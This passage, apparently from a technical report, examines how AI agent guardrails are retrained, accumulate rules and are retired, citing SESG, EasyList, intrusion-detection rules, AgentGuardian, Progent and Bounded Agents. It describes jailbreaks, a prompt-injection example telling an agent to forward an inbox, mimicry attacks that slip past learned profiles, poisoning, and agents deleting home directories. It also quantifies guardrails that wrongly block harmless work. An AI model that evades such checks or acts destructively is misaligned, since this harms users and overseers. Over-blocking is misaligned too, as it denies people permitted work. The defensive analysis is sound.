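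Validation also takes many labeled decisions. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many a company would need in order to certify, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of the decisions a system acts on are correct. If 95% are correct, 179 labeled decisions give an 80% chance of passing. Certifying 50 tools separately takes 450 decisions per tool, or 22,500 in all. If 91% are correct, the requirement rises to 13,407 per tool. Few companies could label that many decisions after each model release.

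### A guardrail in constant retraining

Since April 2026, Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, has used a system called SESG to retrain a guardrail as new threats appear. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The guardrail is a small language model that labels conversations harmful or harmless. SESG addresses new jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a harmful request so that a model complies. It also addresses new categories of harm that the guardrail never learned about, even when the requests use ordinary language.

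Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreaks from customers, its own tests, research papers and online forums. To find new categories, SESG also gives each conversation *x* a novelty score:

*s*(*x*) = average of (1 − cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x′*))) over the ten nearest training conversations *x′*

Here φ is a model that turns a conversation into a list of numbers, so that conversations with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means that nothing in the training data has a similar meaning. SESG scores each training conversation against the rest, then keeps a new conversation if it scores higher than 99% of them. About 1% of familiar traffic would also pass this test, so SESG groups the conversations it keeps and alerts people only to groups of at least 30. A person then decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless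 change in traffic, or noise.

An update begins once a person has confirmed the threat:

1. Language models write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new category, each harmless example is on the same subject as the harmful ones. A request for help with gambling, for instance, has a counterpart that discourages it.
2. SESG checks the examples and tests the current guardrail on them. It keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and a sample of the rest.
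3. It trains a new guardrail from the original base model, using everything it has kept from this and earlier updates.
4. It releases the new version if F1 on the new threat is at least 0.95 and F1 on every earlier one has dropped by no more than 0.05. If F1 on the new threat is below 0.90, SESG generates new examples. In other cases it runs an extra round of training on the mistakes. After two failures, a person takes over.

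Ming and colleagues report six updates in detail. The table gives F1 for the original guardrail, the version after all six updates, and a rival system called AdaptiveGuard.

| Threat | Original | After six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Misinformation about territorial claims | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
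| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The original guardrail missed 57% of harmful requests about gambling and blocked 67% of harmless role-play. On six general safety tests, the final version did slightly better than the original on five and almost the same on the sixth.

Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of people's time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. From April to June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write its examples are weak in such languages.

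*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) works without human confirmation. It calculates the average internal representation of the safe prompts and of the unsafe prompts in its training data. If a new prompt is too far from both averages, it treats the prompt as a new jailbreak and updates a small part of the model. In its designers' tests, it typically needed two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack.

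In Ming and colleagues' test, however, the two kinds of misinformation never triggered an update to AdaptiveGuard because they were in plain language and resembled ordinary traffic. *Confidently Wrong* found a related problem with prompt injection detectors. The difference in vocabulary between old and new inputs didn't predict how badly a detector would fail.

SESG's novelty score also measures distance, but it compares meaning as well as form. Ming and colleagues don't report how many threats it found, and they write that new categories surface mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through. SESG's advantage may therefore come largely from people reporting and confirming problems. The designers deliberately keep the human check, partly because it makes the system harder to poison.

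The developer ran this comparison itself, and its main test sets came from its own traffic. The updated guardrail also scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on three sets of jailbreaks that the team reproduced from published research, so it didn't just memorize Sangfor's examples. Outsiders could run a tougher test of how a guardrail performs when attacks arrive in their real order. They could use a collection of dated queries such as *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023.

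Neither test would show whether SESG could protect an agent from harmful actions. SESG screens single requests and single exchanges, not tool calls. It also needs about 30 examples of a threat before it starts, which a company can tolerate if the examples are conversations about gambling but not if they are deleted databases. The 16 to 24 hours start when someone confirms the threat, so they exclude any time it went unnoticed.

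### What retraining forgets

Regular retraining helps against new kinds of attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a malware detector on the first three months of a 14-month collection and tested it on each later month. Malware families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70% to 96% of the malware from these new families, compared with 97% to 99% from known families. In the last two months, a version retrained every month caught 99.5% of all malware, while the original caught 96.2%.

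Retraining methods differ in how they treat old examples. Windowing discards examples older than a cutoff, such as 90 days. Decay keeps older examples but gives them less weight. With a half-life of 30 days, an example that is *t* days old has 2^(−*t*/30) times the weight of a new one. Fawcett suggested a similar method for tracking the changing share of spam. SESG retrains on all the examples it has kept.

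Suppose the company with the payroll rule has 40 labels from before it hired the outside firm, all "harmful", and ten from today, all "harmless". If the system gives every label equal weight when it retrains, the old labels outweigh the new ones four to one, and the rule stays. If the old labels are 90 days old and the half-life is 30 days, each counts for one-eighth, so their total weight is five and the ten new labels outweigh them. A 60-day window would drop the old labels altogether.

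If an agent emptied someone's home directory a year ago and it hasn't happened since, the 60-day window has discarded the incident, and under decay it counts for about one five-thousandth of a new one. Deleting a home directory is still as harmful, but only the system that kept everything has a useful example of it.

The right choice therefore depends on the type of drift. *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (2021) found that real drift always requires a system to discard at least part of what it has learned, while much of that knowledge remains valid under virtual drift. An automatic system can't easily identify the type, because real drift may leave no trace in the logs.

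Old patterns also return. Wang, Irani and Pu analyzed 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013 in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013). Business news was the most common topic until 2004, after which the leading topic changed more often. But the share of spam with web links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012. Guerra and colleagues found signs that some spammers in 2010 had gone back to a tactic from 2006 that the newest SpamAssassin release no longer detected well. The researchers suggested combining old filters with new ones.

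Updating an existing model can make it worse at detecting old threats even when no data is discarded, because new training overwrites some of what it learned before. AdaptiveGuard limits this by changing only a small part of the model, and after its last update it had a typical F1 of 0.85 on the original kinds of prompt. SESG avoids the problem by starting each version from the base model. But its release test compares each version only with the one before, so F1 on an old threat could fall by 0.05 in every update, or 0.30 over six updates, and each version would still pass. That didn't happen in practice, and F1 on classical Chinese requests fell only from 0.967 to 0.962 over the last five updates. Comparing each version with the best earlier one would rule out this kind of gradual decline.

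Agent developers probably need to keep records of serious incidents longer than records of harmless work. SpamAssassin does the opposite, keeping good mail for scoring much longer than spam, which makes sense when fresh spam is plentiful. Agents produce few serious incidents, so developers should keep each one until someone decides that the action is no longer harmful. They should also record why it was harmful, so that a later reviewer can make that decision. Records of harmless work are plentiful, and the work changes as teams change, so most of these records can expire once they are a year old. If they expire sooner, the guardrail will have no examples of jobs that run only at the end of the year.

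## What it costs to maintain a growing list of rules

Developers who write a rule after every serious incident and seldom delete one end up with a long list. In most agent guardrails, a match on any single rule blocks the action, so each new rule can add false positives. If each of *n* rules blocks a share *e* of harmless actions, and the rules make their mistakes independently, the guardrail as a whole blocks this share:

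1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

A rule that wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless actions looks very good in a test, but 200 such rules together block about 9.5% of them. At that rate, an agent that needs 50 actions for a task has a 99% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

Overlap between the rules lowers the total. If all 200 wrongly blocked the same actions, the guardrail would block only 0.05% of harmless actions. If no two rules wrongly blocked the same action, it would block 10%, so independence is close to the worst case. Most lists probably fall in between, because rules written after similar incidents tend to block the same harmless actions. With 40 groups of five near-duplicates, the total would be about 2%, but a developer who wanted to unblock one of those actions would have to correct all five rules in its group.

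If 200 independent rules together are to block at most 1% of harmless actions, each can block at most about 0.005%. By the rule of three, developers need about 60,000 harmless actions without a false alarm to show that a rule meets this limit. They can reuse the same logged actions for every rule, but someone has to check that the actions are harmless.

### EasyList's unused rules

EasyList is a public list of rules that popular ad blockers use to decide what to remove from web pages. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2020) reports that contributors added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146 over nine years. Half of the removed rules had been on the list for more than 3.8 years.

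The team visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018, recorded every request the pages made, and checked the requests against the list to see which rules still matched any. They left out rules that only hide part of a page. Of the remaining rules, 90.16% never matched a request. Rules added during the study were about as likely to match as older ones, but those that did match did so much less often, averaging 0.65 matches a day compared with 6.14 for older rules. One rule from 2010, whose search terms include "/ads/" in an image's address, matched 748,330 times.

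The true share of useless rules is probably lower than Snyder and colleagues measured, because their program never logged in, opened at most four pages per site each day, and ran from Amazon's data centers, which some sites block. They also counted every match equally, though a rule that matches once may stop something much worse than an advertisement.

Part of the growth came from advertisers changing addresses. Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found in *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* that EasyList's editors had added 8,541 addresses belonging to a single ad network, PopAds, since September 2016 and removed only 38. An opponent can make a list grow almost without limit when a rule checks something the opponent can easily change.

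Using archived web pages, Alrizah and colleagues also found that on more than half of the sites affected by false positives, EasyList had been blocking legitimate content for over a month before anyone reported it. After a report, the editors took about two days on average to correct the error. Within six months, changes to EasyList broke the buy buttons on one shopping site and the video player on Animal Planet's site, according to the trade publication Digiday.

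In about two-thirds of the false positives that the team could reproduce, the editors wrote a rule that wrongly matched existing content. In the other third, the site's designers gave legitimate content a name or address that an existing rule covered.

### Wikipedia's limit on conditions

Wikipedia's edit filters check a change to an article before the site publishes it, and can warn the editor or reject the change. Volunteers introduced them to stop obvious but persistent vandalism, so that people could spend their time on other problems, according to Vaseva's master's thesis, *You shall not publish*. Users with a special permission, called edit filter managers, maintain the filters and discuss them on a public noticeboard. One version of the noticeboard shows 324 active filters and 47 "stale" ones, which had matched nothing in the past 30 days. A manager can switch a filter off without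 deleting it.

The software limits how many conditions the filters can check on each edit. According to a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, the project's bug tracker, developers had set English Wikipedia's limit at 1,000 to protect the site's performance. Wikipedia's *Edit filter/Documentation* gives a later limit of 2,000 and calls the number arbitrary. It also says the count is a poor measure of how much work a filter creates, since one condition can take far longer to check than another. The filters on the noticeboard used about 996 conditions, just under the old limit.

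An edit that reaches the limit hasn't passed all the filters. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Edits which hit the condition limit should be tagged* proposes labeling these edits, partly because they are likely to be bad and partly to help managers find the most demanding filters. Such edits may be uncommon. In a sample quoted in another Phabricator discussion, one of 3,574 actions had reached the 1,000-condition limit, and 22 had matched a filter. A participant suggested switching off some rarely used filters.

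The same discussion shows how an exception can waste time. One filter exempted a small group of trusted volunteers before searching an edit's text for certain patterns. Almost nobody belonged to the group, so for nearly every edit the filter checked membership and then had to search the text anyway.

An agent guardrail with a time limit needs a policy for actions it hasn't finished checking. If it allows them, adding rules can weaken protection, and an attacker may try to construct an action that takes a long time to check. If it blocks them, slow rules cause false positives even when they match nothing. Running the rules that guard against the most serious harm first would reduce both problems.

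### Which intrusion rules find real incidents

Network intrusion detection systems compare traffic with a list of rules and raise alerts for analysts to check. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied a security company that monitored hundreds of customers' networks using its own rules and those of two suppliers. The table shows how many of the company's roughly 130,000 rules contributed at each stage.

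| | Number | Rules involved |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 62.3 million | 19,744 |
| Incidents that analysts investigated | 150,437 | 6,720 |
| Incidents that posed a risk to the customer | 13,589 | 2,618 |
| Successful attacks | 106 | 80 |

About 85% of the rules have no recorded alerts. Some of these rules were too new to have any, because the alert records end in mid-2018 and the rule records continue to 2021. This gap doesn't affect the pattern among the active rules. 672 rules produced 80% of all alerts, and analysts investigated alerts from only 89 of them.

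When a few rules cause most of the false positives in an agent's guardrail, correcting those few can prevent most false positives. Suppose ten of the 200 rules cause 80% of the false positives, at a rate of 0.8% each, and the other 190 have a rate of about 0.01% each. The guardrail blocks about 9.5% of harmless actions. Correcting the ten worst rules would lower that to about 2%. Deleting the other 190 would lower it much less and remove nearly all the protection.

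The company's own rules made up about 3% of the list but contributed to 27% of the incidents that analysts judged real. Their average precision was 0.74, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for the suppliers' rules. The company had written them for threats to its own customers that the suppliers didn't cover well, which gives some support to learning from one's own incidents. Its analysts could also tell the rules' developers directly what went wrong. Rules that had caused at least one false incident averaged 1.74 updates, twice as many as rules that had caused only real ones.

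Seven of the company's rule developers and analysts told Vermeer and colleagues that the rules they deleted were mostly ones that flooded analysts with alerts. If a rule stayed quiet, one said, "there's no process to evict this rule." Quiet rules still take up running time and someone has to understand them, so keeping them is reasonable only as long as that burden is very small.

### Rules that never settle

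People who maintain rules spend much of their time adjusting old ones. In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) traced 6,859 rules for finding attacks in computer logs. The rules came from two public collections, the volunteer project Sigma and one run by the software company Splunk. For 56% of the rules, maintainers had changed what the rule detects at least once. About 30% of the rules that were at least three years old had such a change more than two years after release.

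Long and Evans used GPT-5 to compare successive versions of the rules and classify each change as meant to catch more attacks or cause fewer false alarms. Maintainers had done both at different times in 30% of Sigma's rules and 26% of Splunk's. When they broadened a rule and then narrowed it, the typical gap was 44 days for Sigma and 21 for Splunk. These shares depend on GPT-5's classifications, although a separate program that compared the rules' logic usually matched GPT-5's results on whether a rule had changed.

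One of Splunk's rules is meant to detect attackers who create an account and give it administrator rights. Its maintainers switched repeatedly between a version that required only one of these events and a version that required both. About 13 months after one switch back to the broader version, they tried a combination. Long and Evans suggest splitting such a rule in two and sending the alerts to separate queues. An agent guardrail could similarly block the narrow case and ask the user about the broad one.

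### Exceptions to exceptions

Some rules need a new exception every time they grow. Attackers sometimes rename ordinary Windows programs to disguise them, so one Sigma rule compares a program's built-in name with its file name. Whenever the maintainers add a program to the rule, they must also exempt it under its normal file name. Six of the seven revisions whose purpose GPT-5 could identify both broadened and narrowed the rule.

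The deletion rule for agents could develop in the same way. Its exception for temporary files would need an exception of its own after the incidents in which GPT-5.6 confused a temporary directory with the user's home directory:

*r(e) = destructive_os_inst(e) ∧ ¬(is_temp_file(e) ∧ ¬is_home_dir(e))*

The rule now allows deleting temporary files unless the target is also the home directory. Each further condition doubles the number of combinations, so a rule with ten conditions has 1,024. Some combinations can't occur, but someone has to work out which ones.

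Exceptions can also conflict with other rules. In EasyList, an exception overrides every blocking rule that matches the same request, including rules that other people wrote later. Alrizah and colleagues counted 869 cases in which editors corrected a false positive by adding an exception. An exception is quick to add, but it leaves the faulty rule in place and creates another entry to maintain.

An old exception can let through what a rule was meant to block. EasyList's editors exempted a video site in 2010. The site's address lapsed in 2016, and someone then used it to deliver advertisements, which the editors discovered in January 2017. In another case, the editors wrote an exception that applied to any address containing two specific pieces of text. A news site put both pieces in the addresses of its advertisements, and the abuse was discovered nearly three years after the exception was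 written. An agent guardrail that exempts a trusted website or tool has the same weakness if the website or tool changes owners.

### When the author has left

Five contributors made 77% of the changes to EasyList, and Snyder and colleagues say they rely on undocumented rules of thumb. If one of them left, a successor might not know which odd-looking rules still mattered. Reading the rules would help only partly. GPT-5 couldn't determine from the text whether a revision had broadened or narrowed the rule for 16.5% of Sigma revisions and 34.6% of Splunk revisions. Some of those revisions had switched the rule to a different kind of log, so their effect depended on what each company recorded.

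Even a change meant only to tidy a rule can break it. A maintainer rewriting a condition in one of Splunk's rules accidentally reversed it. Each agent rule should therefore come with the incident that prompted it, a harmless action it must allow, and the name of the person or team responsible for it. A new maintainer can then test a change against the incident and the harmless action without guessing what the author intended.

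Reviewing complaints also takes time, and much of that work produces nothing. EasyList's forum received 17,968 reports of missed advertisements over nine years, and 29% got no reply. Of the reports editors rejected, 63% didn't include enough detail. An agent guardrail can avoid some of this wasted work by automatically attaching the trace and the rule's name to each complaint.

### Appending or rebuilding

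Some agent systems only add rules. SED, for example, has no operation that deletes an old policy. HARD makes the smallest change that corrects the latest failures, according to Ruan and colleagues, so its older patterns tend to stay. Small additions are quick to write and easy to undo, because the rest of the list stays the same.

A list built one incident at a time depends on the order of the incidents. Suppose an agent deletes the home directory, then a project folder, then a shared drive. A system that handles each incident separately may write three narrow rules. Given all three at once, it might have written a single rule that protects everything outside the current project.

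LiSA regenerates its policies from all the reports it has collected instead of adding to a growing list. Kim and colleagues chose this design because they expected a system that only added policies to accumulate overlapping ones. The model has to read only the new reports, so the amount of work depends mainly on how many there are. However, a policy keeps its record of confirmations and contradictions from use only if the rebuild leaves its wording unchanged.

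Rebuilding also makes it easier to recover from poisoning. If developers find a false report, they can delete it and regenerate the rules without it. In a system that only adds rules, they would have to find every rule that the report had influenced.

The main risk of a rebuild is that it changes many rules at once. Rules that worked may disappear, and so may manual corrections, unless the developer saved them as examples. If the system rebuilds only from recent incidents, it can also drop a rule because that rule prevented the incidents that would have justified keeping it.

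Rebuilding can also be too slow in an emergency, since even an automated system like SESG takes most of a day for each update. Developers can combine the two methods by adding a narrow rule immediately and rebuilding the list every few months. Before they release the rebuilt list, they should compare its decisions with those of the old list.

### Expiry dates and returning attacks

A rule with an expiry date switches off unless somebody renews it, so forgotten rules don't stay active forever. SpamAssassin's rule against messages dated 2010 or later would have done no damage if it had expired at the end of 2009.

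An attacker can return to an old method once the rule against it is removed. One developer told Vermeer and colleagues that an old rule might miss the new version of a malicious tool, but that somebody could still use the old version. Guerra and colleagues found that some spammers did go back to an earlier tactic. When a rule stops matching anything, the attack may no longer exist, or attackers may have given up on it because the rule works.

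Quiet rules can suddenly become active, too. Vermeer and colleagues examined 50 of the 672 rules that caused most of the alerts. Of those 50, 28% had been mostly quiet until a single event set them off, sometimes thousands of times in a day. A test that looked only at the past 30 days could have classed these rules as stale. But it's unclear how much protection they provided, since analysts never investigated alerts from most of the 672.

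Automatic expiry suits exceptions better than blocking rules. If an exception expires, the guardrail blocks more and the user or the agent can object, but an expired blocking rule has no visible effect until harm occurs. Exceptions for particular websites or contractors could therefore expire after a year, while blocking rules stay in force and someone decides on a set review date whether to keep them.

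### A test for retiring a rule

The review can begin by switching the rule off and replaying the stored incidents it covers. If other rules still catch all of them and their close variants, the rule is probably redundant and can be removed. For instance, OpenAI's index of public web addresses might make a long list of addresses from old data thefts unnecessary.

For the remaining rules, reviewers can compare the harm a rule might prevent in a year with the cost of keeping it. They need five numbers:

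- *h*, the number of harmful actions that only this rule blocked in the past year
- *f*, the number of harmless actions that only this rule blocked
- *S*, the cost of letting one harmful action through
- *c*, the cost of one wrongful block
- *m*, the yearly cost of running and maintaining the rule

The log doesn't separate *h* from *f*, so a person has to judge a sample of the blocked actions. Because *h* is usually small, reviewers should replace it with a cautious upper limit, *u*. If harmful actions arrive independently and at a steady rate, the 95% limit is 3.0 when *h* is zero, 4.7 when it is one, and 6.3 when it is two. They keep the rule if

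*u* × *S* > *f* × *c* + *m*

Here are three invented rules, with *c* at $2 and *m* at $100:

| Rule against | *h* | *f* | *S* | Harm it might prevent | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the home directory | 0 | 10 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $120 |
| Sending payroll files outside the company | 1 | 300 | $5,000 | $23,500 | $700 |
| Leaving extra files in a shared folder | 0 | 200 | $20 | $60 | $500 |

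The reviewers should keep the first rule, although it blocked nothing harmful all year. With the same costs and no harmful matches, they would retire it only if a missed deletion cost less than $40. The second rule is also worth keeping, but its 300 wrongful blocks are a good reason to narrow it, perhaps by exempting the firm that runs the payroll. They should retire the third rule.

The formula can't account for an attacker who notices that a rule has been removed. If the harm is severe and an attacker could profit from it, the rule should stay until the agent can no longer take the action, for example because the company has removed the tool. *f* will also be too low unless the past year includes the agent's rarer jobs, such as closing the annual accounts.

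A retired rule can continue to run in the background. Snyder and colleagues tested this with EasyList by checking 3,259 commonly used rules before each request and about 36,000 others afterward. When a rule in the second group matched, the ad blocker moved it to the first. Over 10,000 sites, 186 rules moved back, and only 138 unwanted requests got through. Each request waited 62.5% less time for a decision. Deleting the rarely used rules was also fast, but the browser then contacted about 18,000 more outside sites. It also blocked some legitimate requests, because the deleted entries included exceptions that the remaining rules needed.

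This method always lets the first unwanted request through. That is acceptable for advertisements and for agent actions that people can undo, but a rule against leaking passwords has to run before the agent acts.

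## Learning what to permit instead of what to block

A rule built from an incident comes too late for the first victim, such as the owner of the first database an agent wipes. Researchers sometimes find the problem before a criminal does, as Radware did with ChatGPT's Gmail leak. But there is no end to the harmful things an agent could do, so researchers can't test them all.

In a 2005 essay, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, the firewall designer Marcus Ranum called the practice of listing what to block "enumerating badness." A typical antivirus program of the time recognized more than 75,000 viruses, and some industry analysts estimated that 200 to 700 new threats appeared each month. Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs on it. He argued that it would be far easier to list those 30 (an allowlist) and let nothing else run than to keep a list of viruses (a blocklist).

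Executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list every legitimate program. He responded by asking how they could be in charge of technology without knowing what it was doing.

That answer works less well for agents. The shell would be one entry on Ranum's list, yet an agent can use it to do almost anything, including emptying the home directory. An allowlist for agents therefore has to cover what the agent does with each tool, and that list can be very long too. People also give agents new kinds of work that nobody could have listed in advance.

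Permissions also need upkeep, because one that was right when the agent prepared a message may be wrong by the time the message is sent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a recipient's contact details changing, or someone withdrawing approval, while the message is waiting to go out.

Still, mistakes in an allowlist are usually safer to learn from than mistakes in a blocklist, because a missing entry stops legitimate work and the user complains, whereas a gap in a blocklist lets harm through, perhaps without anyone noticing. The danger is that users who approve 97% of permission prompts will soon add almost anything to the allowlist.

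### Profiles of normal behavior

Security researchers were learning allowlists from logs by the mid-1990s. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the system calls that programs make in normal use. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. From these records, the team built a list of which calls follow which, up to a few places apart. Their monitor then counted the pairs in later runs that were not on the list.

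In the team's small example, the normal record has eight calls. The monitor compares each call with the next three, which makes 18 pairs. Changing one call produces four unfamiliar pairs, a mismatch rate of 22%.

For the mail program sendmail, the team made up 112 messages to cover as many normal uses as possible. These produced over 1.5 million system calls, but the profile had only about 1,500 entries. Roughly 5% to 32% of the system-call sequences from other common programs didn't match this profile.

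A profile from one site may not suit another. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008), in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, reviewed the research that followed. Only 29% of the sequences in a printing program's profile from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also appeared in one from the University of New Mexico. Each site therefore has to learn its own profile. If the learning period is too short, false alarms follow, and if an attack happens during it, the attack becomes part of the profile. (An attacker can also shift a profile gradually, as the tests of ConfGuard showed.)

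Some researchers derived the profile from the program's code instead, which avoids false alarms. But such a profile permits everything the program could do, including rarely used functions that attackers exploit.

The method worked partly because server programs repeat a few tasks with little variation. Earlier systems had profiled people, and critics complained that people's erratic behavior caused false alarms. A coding agent whose tasks change with its user's requests behaves more like a person than like a mail server, but an agent that processes invoices all day may be regular enough to profile.

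Since no profile is complete, Forrest's group also built pH, which delays unfamiliar calls instead of blocking them. It delays an isolated call too briefly for anyone to notice, but the delay grows exponentially when many unfamiliar calls come close together. This could stretch real attacks to hours or days, which gave administrators time to step in.

System administrators also build allowlists from actions that a security policy would have blocked. SELinux, a security system for Linux, can log these actions while letting them go ahead, and a tool called audit2allow turns the log entries into rules that permit them. The tool can't distinguish a missing permission from an attack, so if an intruder was active during logging, it may produce a rule that permits the intruder's actions. A person has to read the rules before using them.

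### Attacks that look normal

An attacker who knows what a profile permits can try to stay within it. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) took a published file-server attack that pH could detect and found a version that would do similar harm without a single mismatch.

The profile did make the attack harder. Wagner and Soto had to drop steps that never occur in the server's normal work, and the disguised version needed 128 extra calls to hide eight harmful ones. Finding this version took them only a few hours once they had written the software. They studied one attack on one program and checked the sequence against the profile without carrying out the attack.

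In practice, the protection depends on how much an attacker can learn about a particular site's profile. Wagner and Soto thought an attacker could study similar machines and use only the behavior they had in common. Forrest and colleagues point to the 29% overlap as an obstacle, but acknowledge that nobody had thoroughly tested how much it hinders attackers. When a company learns an allowlist from its own logs, an attacker gains less from practicing on another copy of the same agent, because they can't easily see that list.

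The early profiles also ignored the details of each call, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the password file. Wagner and Soto recommended checking those details. Checking them matters even more for agents, because most agents send email routinely and the harm depends on the recipient and the contents.

### Learning an agent's permissions

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, present a system that learns both the order of an agent's tool calls and the inputs to each tool:

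1. People use the agent normally during a trial period while the system records its work.
2. The system builds a graph of which tools followed which. Any other order counts as a violation.
3. It groups similar inputs to each tool, and a language model writes text patterns to cover each group.
4. It records the normal range of other values, such as the length of the input, the processing time and the hour of the day.

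A tool call must follow a permitted path and fit at least one group. If it doesn't, the system raises an alert and can stop the agent.

One published policy lets a research agent read files only between 7:33 a.m. and 8:25 p.m. The limits come from the earliest and latest times in the log, so the agent couldn't read a file at 7:15 a.m. The same policy is too loose about which files the agent can read. Abaev and colleagues describe it as limited to certain text files in two folders, but the pattern they print has a third branch that accepts any path without spaces, so it permits nearly any text file. A human reviewer could catch this by reading the rule, and so could a test with a file from a third folder.

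More examples made the patterns stricter, because the model needed enough of them to find what they had in common. With 10 sample runs, the pattern for a file-writing tool accepted any text, while 60 runs produced a much narrower one. A plain list of permitted values would instead have grown with each new example.

The team tested the system on two applications. One researches a topic and emails a summary, and the other diagnoses computer problems. For each application, the system learned from 60 harmless runs, and the team then tested it on 40 new harmless runs and 10 with misleading inputs.

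| | Research assistant | Computer support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading runs missed | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| Harmless runs wrongly blocked | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Harmless requests that failed through the agent's own mistakes | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |

The system also flagged the six runs in the last row, in which the agent invented file names or chose irrelevant tools. Abaev and colleagues reasonably don't count these as false alarms, but counting them, the system would have interrupted 14 of 80 people with harmless requests. At these error rates, if one run in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

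With only 20 misleading runs, the true miss rate could be between about 1% and 32%. Some inputs were also easy to spot, such as an email address with two @ signs. Nobody tried to write a harmful input that matched the learned patterns, which Wagner and Soto had done with system calls. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that text patterns can't reliably separate harmless instructions from malicious ones when a tool accepts free text.

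The trial period must also be free of attacks. The team suggests discarding rare inputs from the log, which would remove some attacks but also rare legitimate jobs, such as preparing the annual accounts.

*PRISM* (2026) learns broader permissions from records of completed tasks. It groups permissions into roles and assigns each new task a role based on the task's description. The average role had 78.3% fewer permissions than full access, and agents completed 78.2% of their tasks.

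### Limits taken from the task

A system can also base an agent's limits on the user's request, without incidents or a record of normal work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy for each task. The policy lists the tools the agent may use and the inputs it may give them, and Progent blocks everything else.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first, the policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for this. Once the agent looks up the account name, the model narrows the policy to permit posts only to that account. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't permit sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

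The model that updates the policy reads the same untrusted messages as the agent, so an attacker might trick it into adding a permission. Progent therefore uses a solver to check whether each updated policy permits any action the old one didn't. If so, someone has to approve the update; otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as good at their tasks, with at most a marginal loss when the team tried other models.

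In these tests, the team approved every new permission automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore had no effect on the 1.0% figure, which mainly reflects how well the model wrote policies. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every added permission, no attack succeeded.

Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so users would see few approval requests. But those are the requests an attacker would want them to approve, and in Anthropic's experiment most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

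*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that Progent checks only tool calls. An attacker who gets the agent to put false information in a summary doesn't need a forbidden tool.

### What the limits cost in usefulness

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a newer system with limits that the agent can't change during a session, and reports exact figures for lost usefulness. Some of the limits forbid combinations of actions that may be harmless one at a time, such as reading private data and then sending something outside the company.

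The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed. In strict mode, the system refused any action that needed approval. In the last column, a simulated person approved those actions.

| Type of work | No limits | Strict | With approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
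| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points in strict mode and 8.6 with approval. Part of the loss is probably unavoidable, because many legitimate tasks also involve reading something and sending it to someone.

In return, the limits worked even when the attacker chose the agent's actions. In 609 tests of this kind, no attempt to steal data or money succeeded. Other attacks sometimes succeeded. In the office tests, the success rate fell from 97.5% to 30% for unwanted calendar entries and from 48.8% to 5% for deletions.

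The forbidden combinations are themselves a short blocklist, and a gap in it can be serious. Each area of work needed three to nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer sequences. On a different benchmark, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing one pair let 39.9% of them through.

The results for Progent and this system aren't directly comparable because the tests used different models and treated approvals differently. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says researchers have no agreed criteria for evaluating such systems, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

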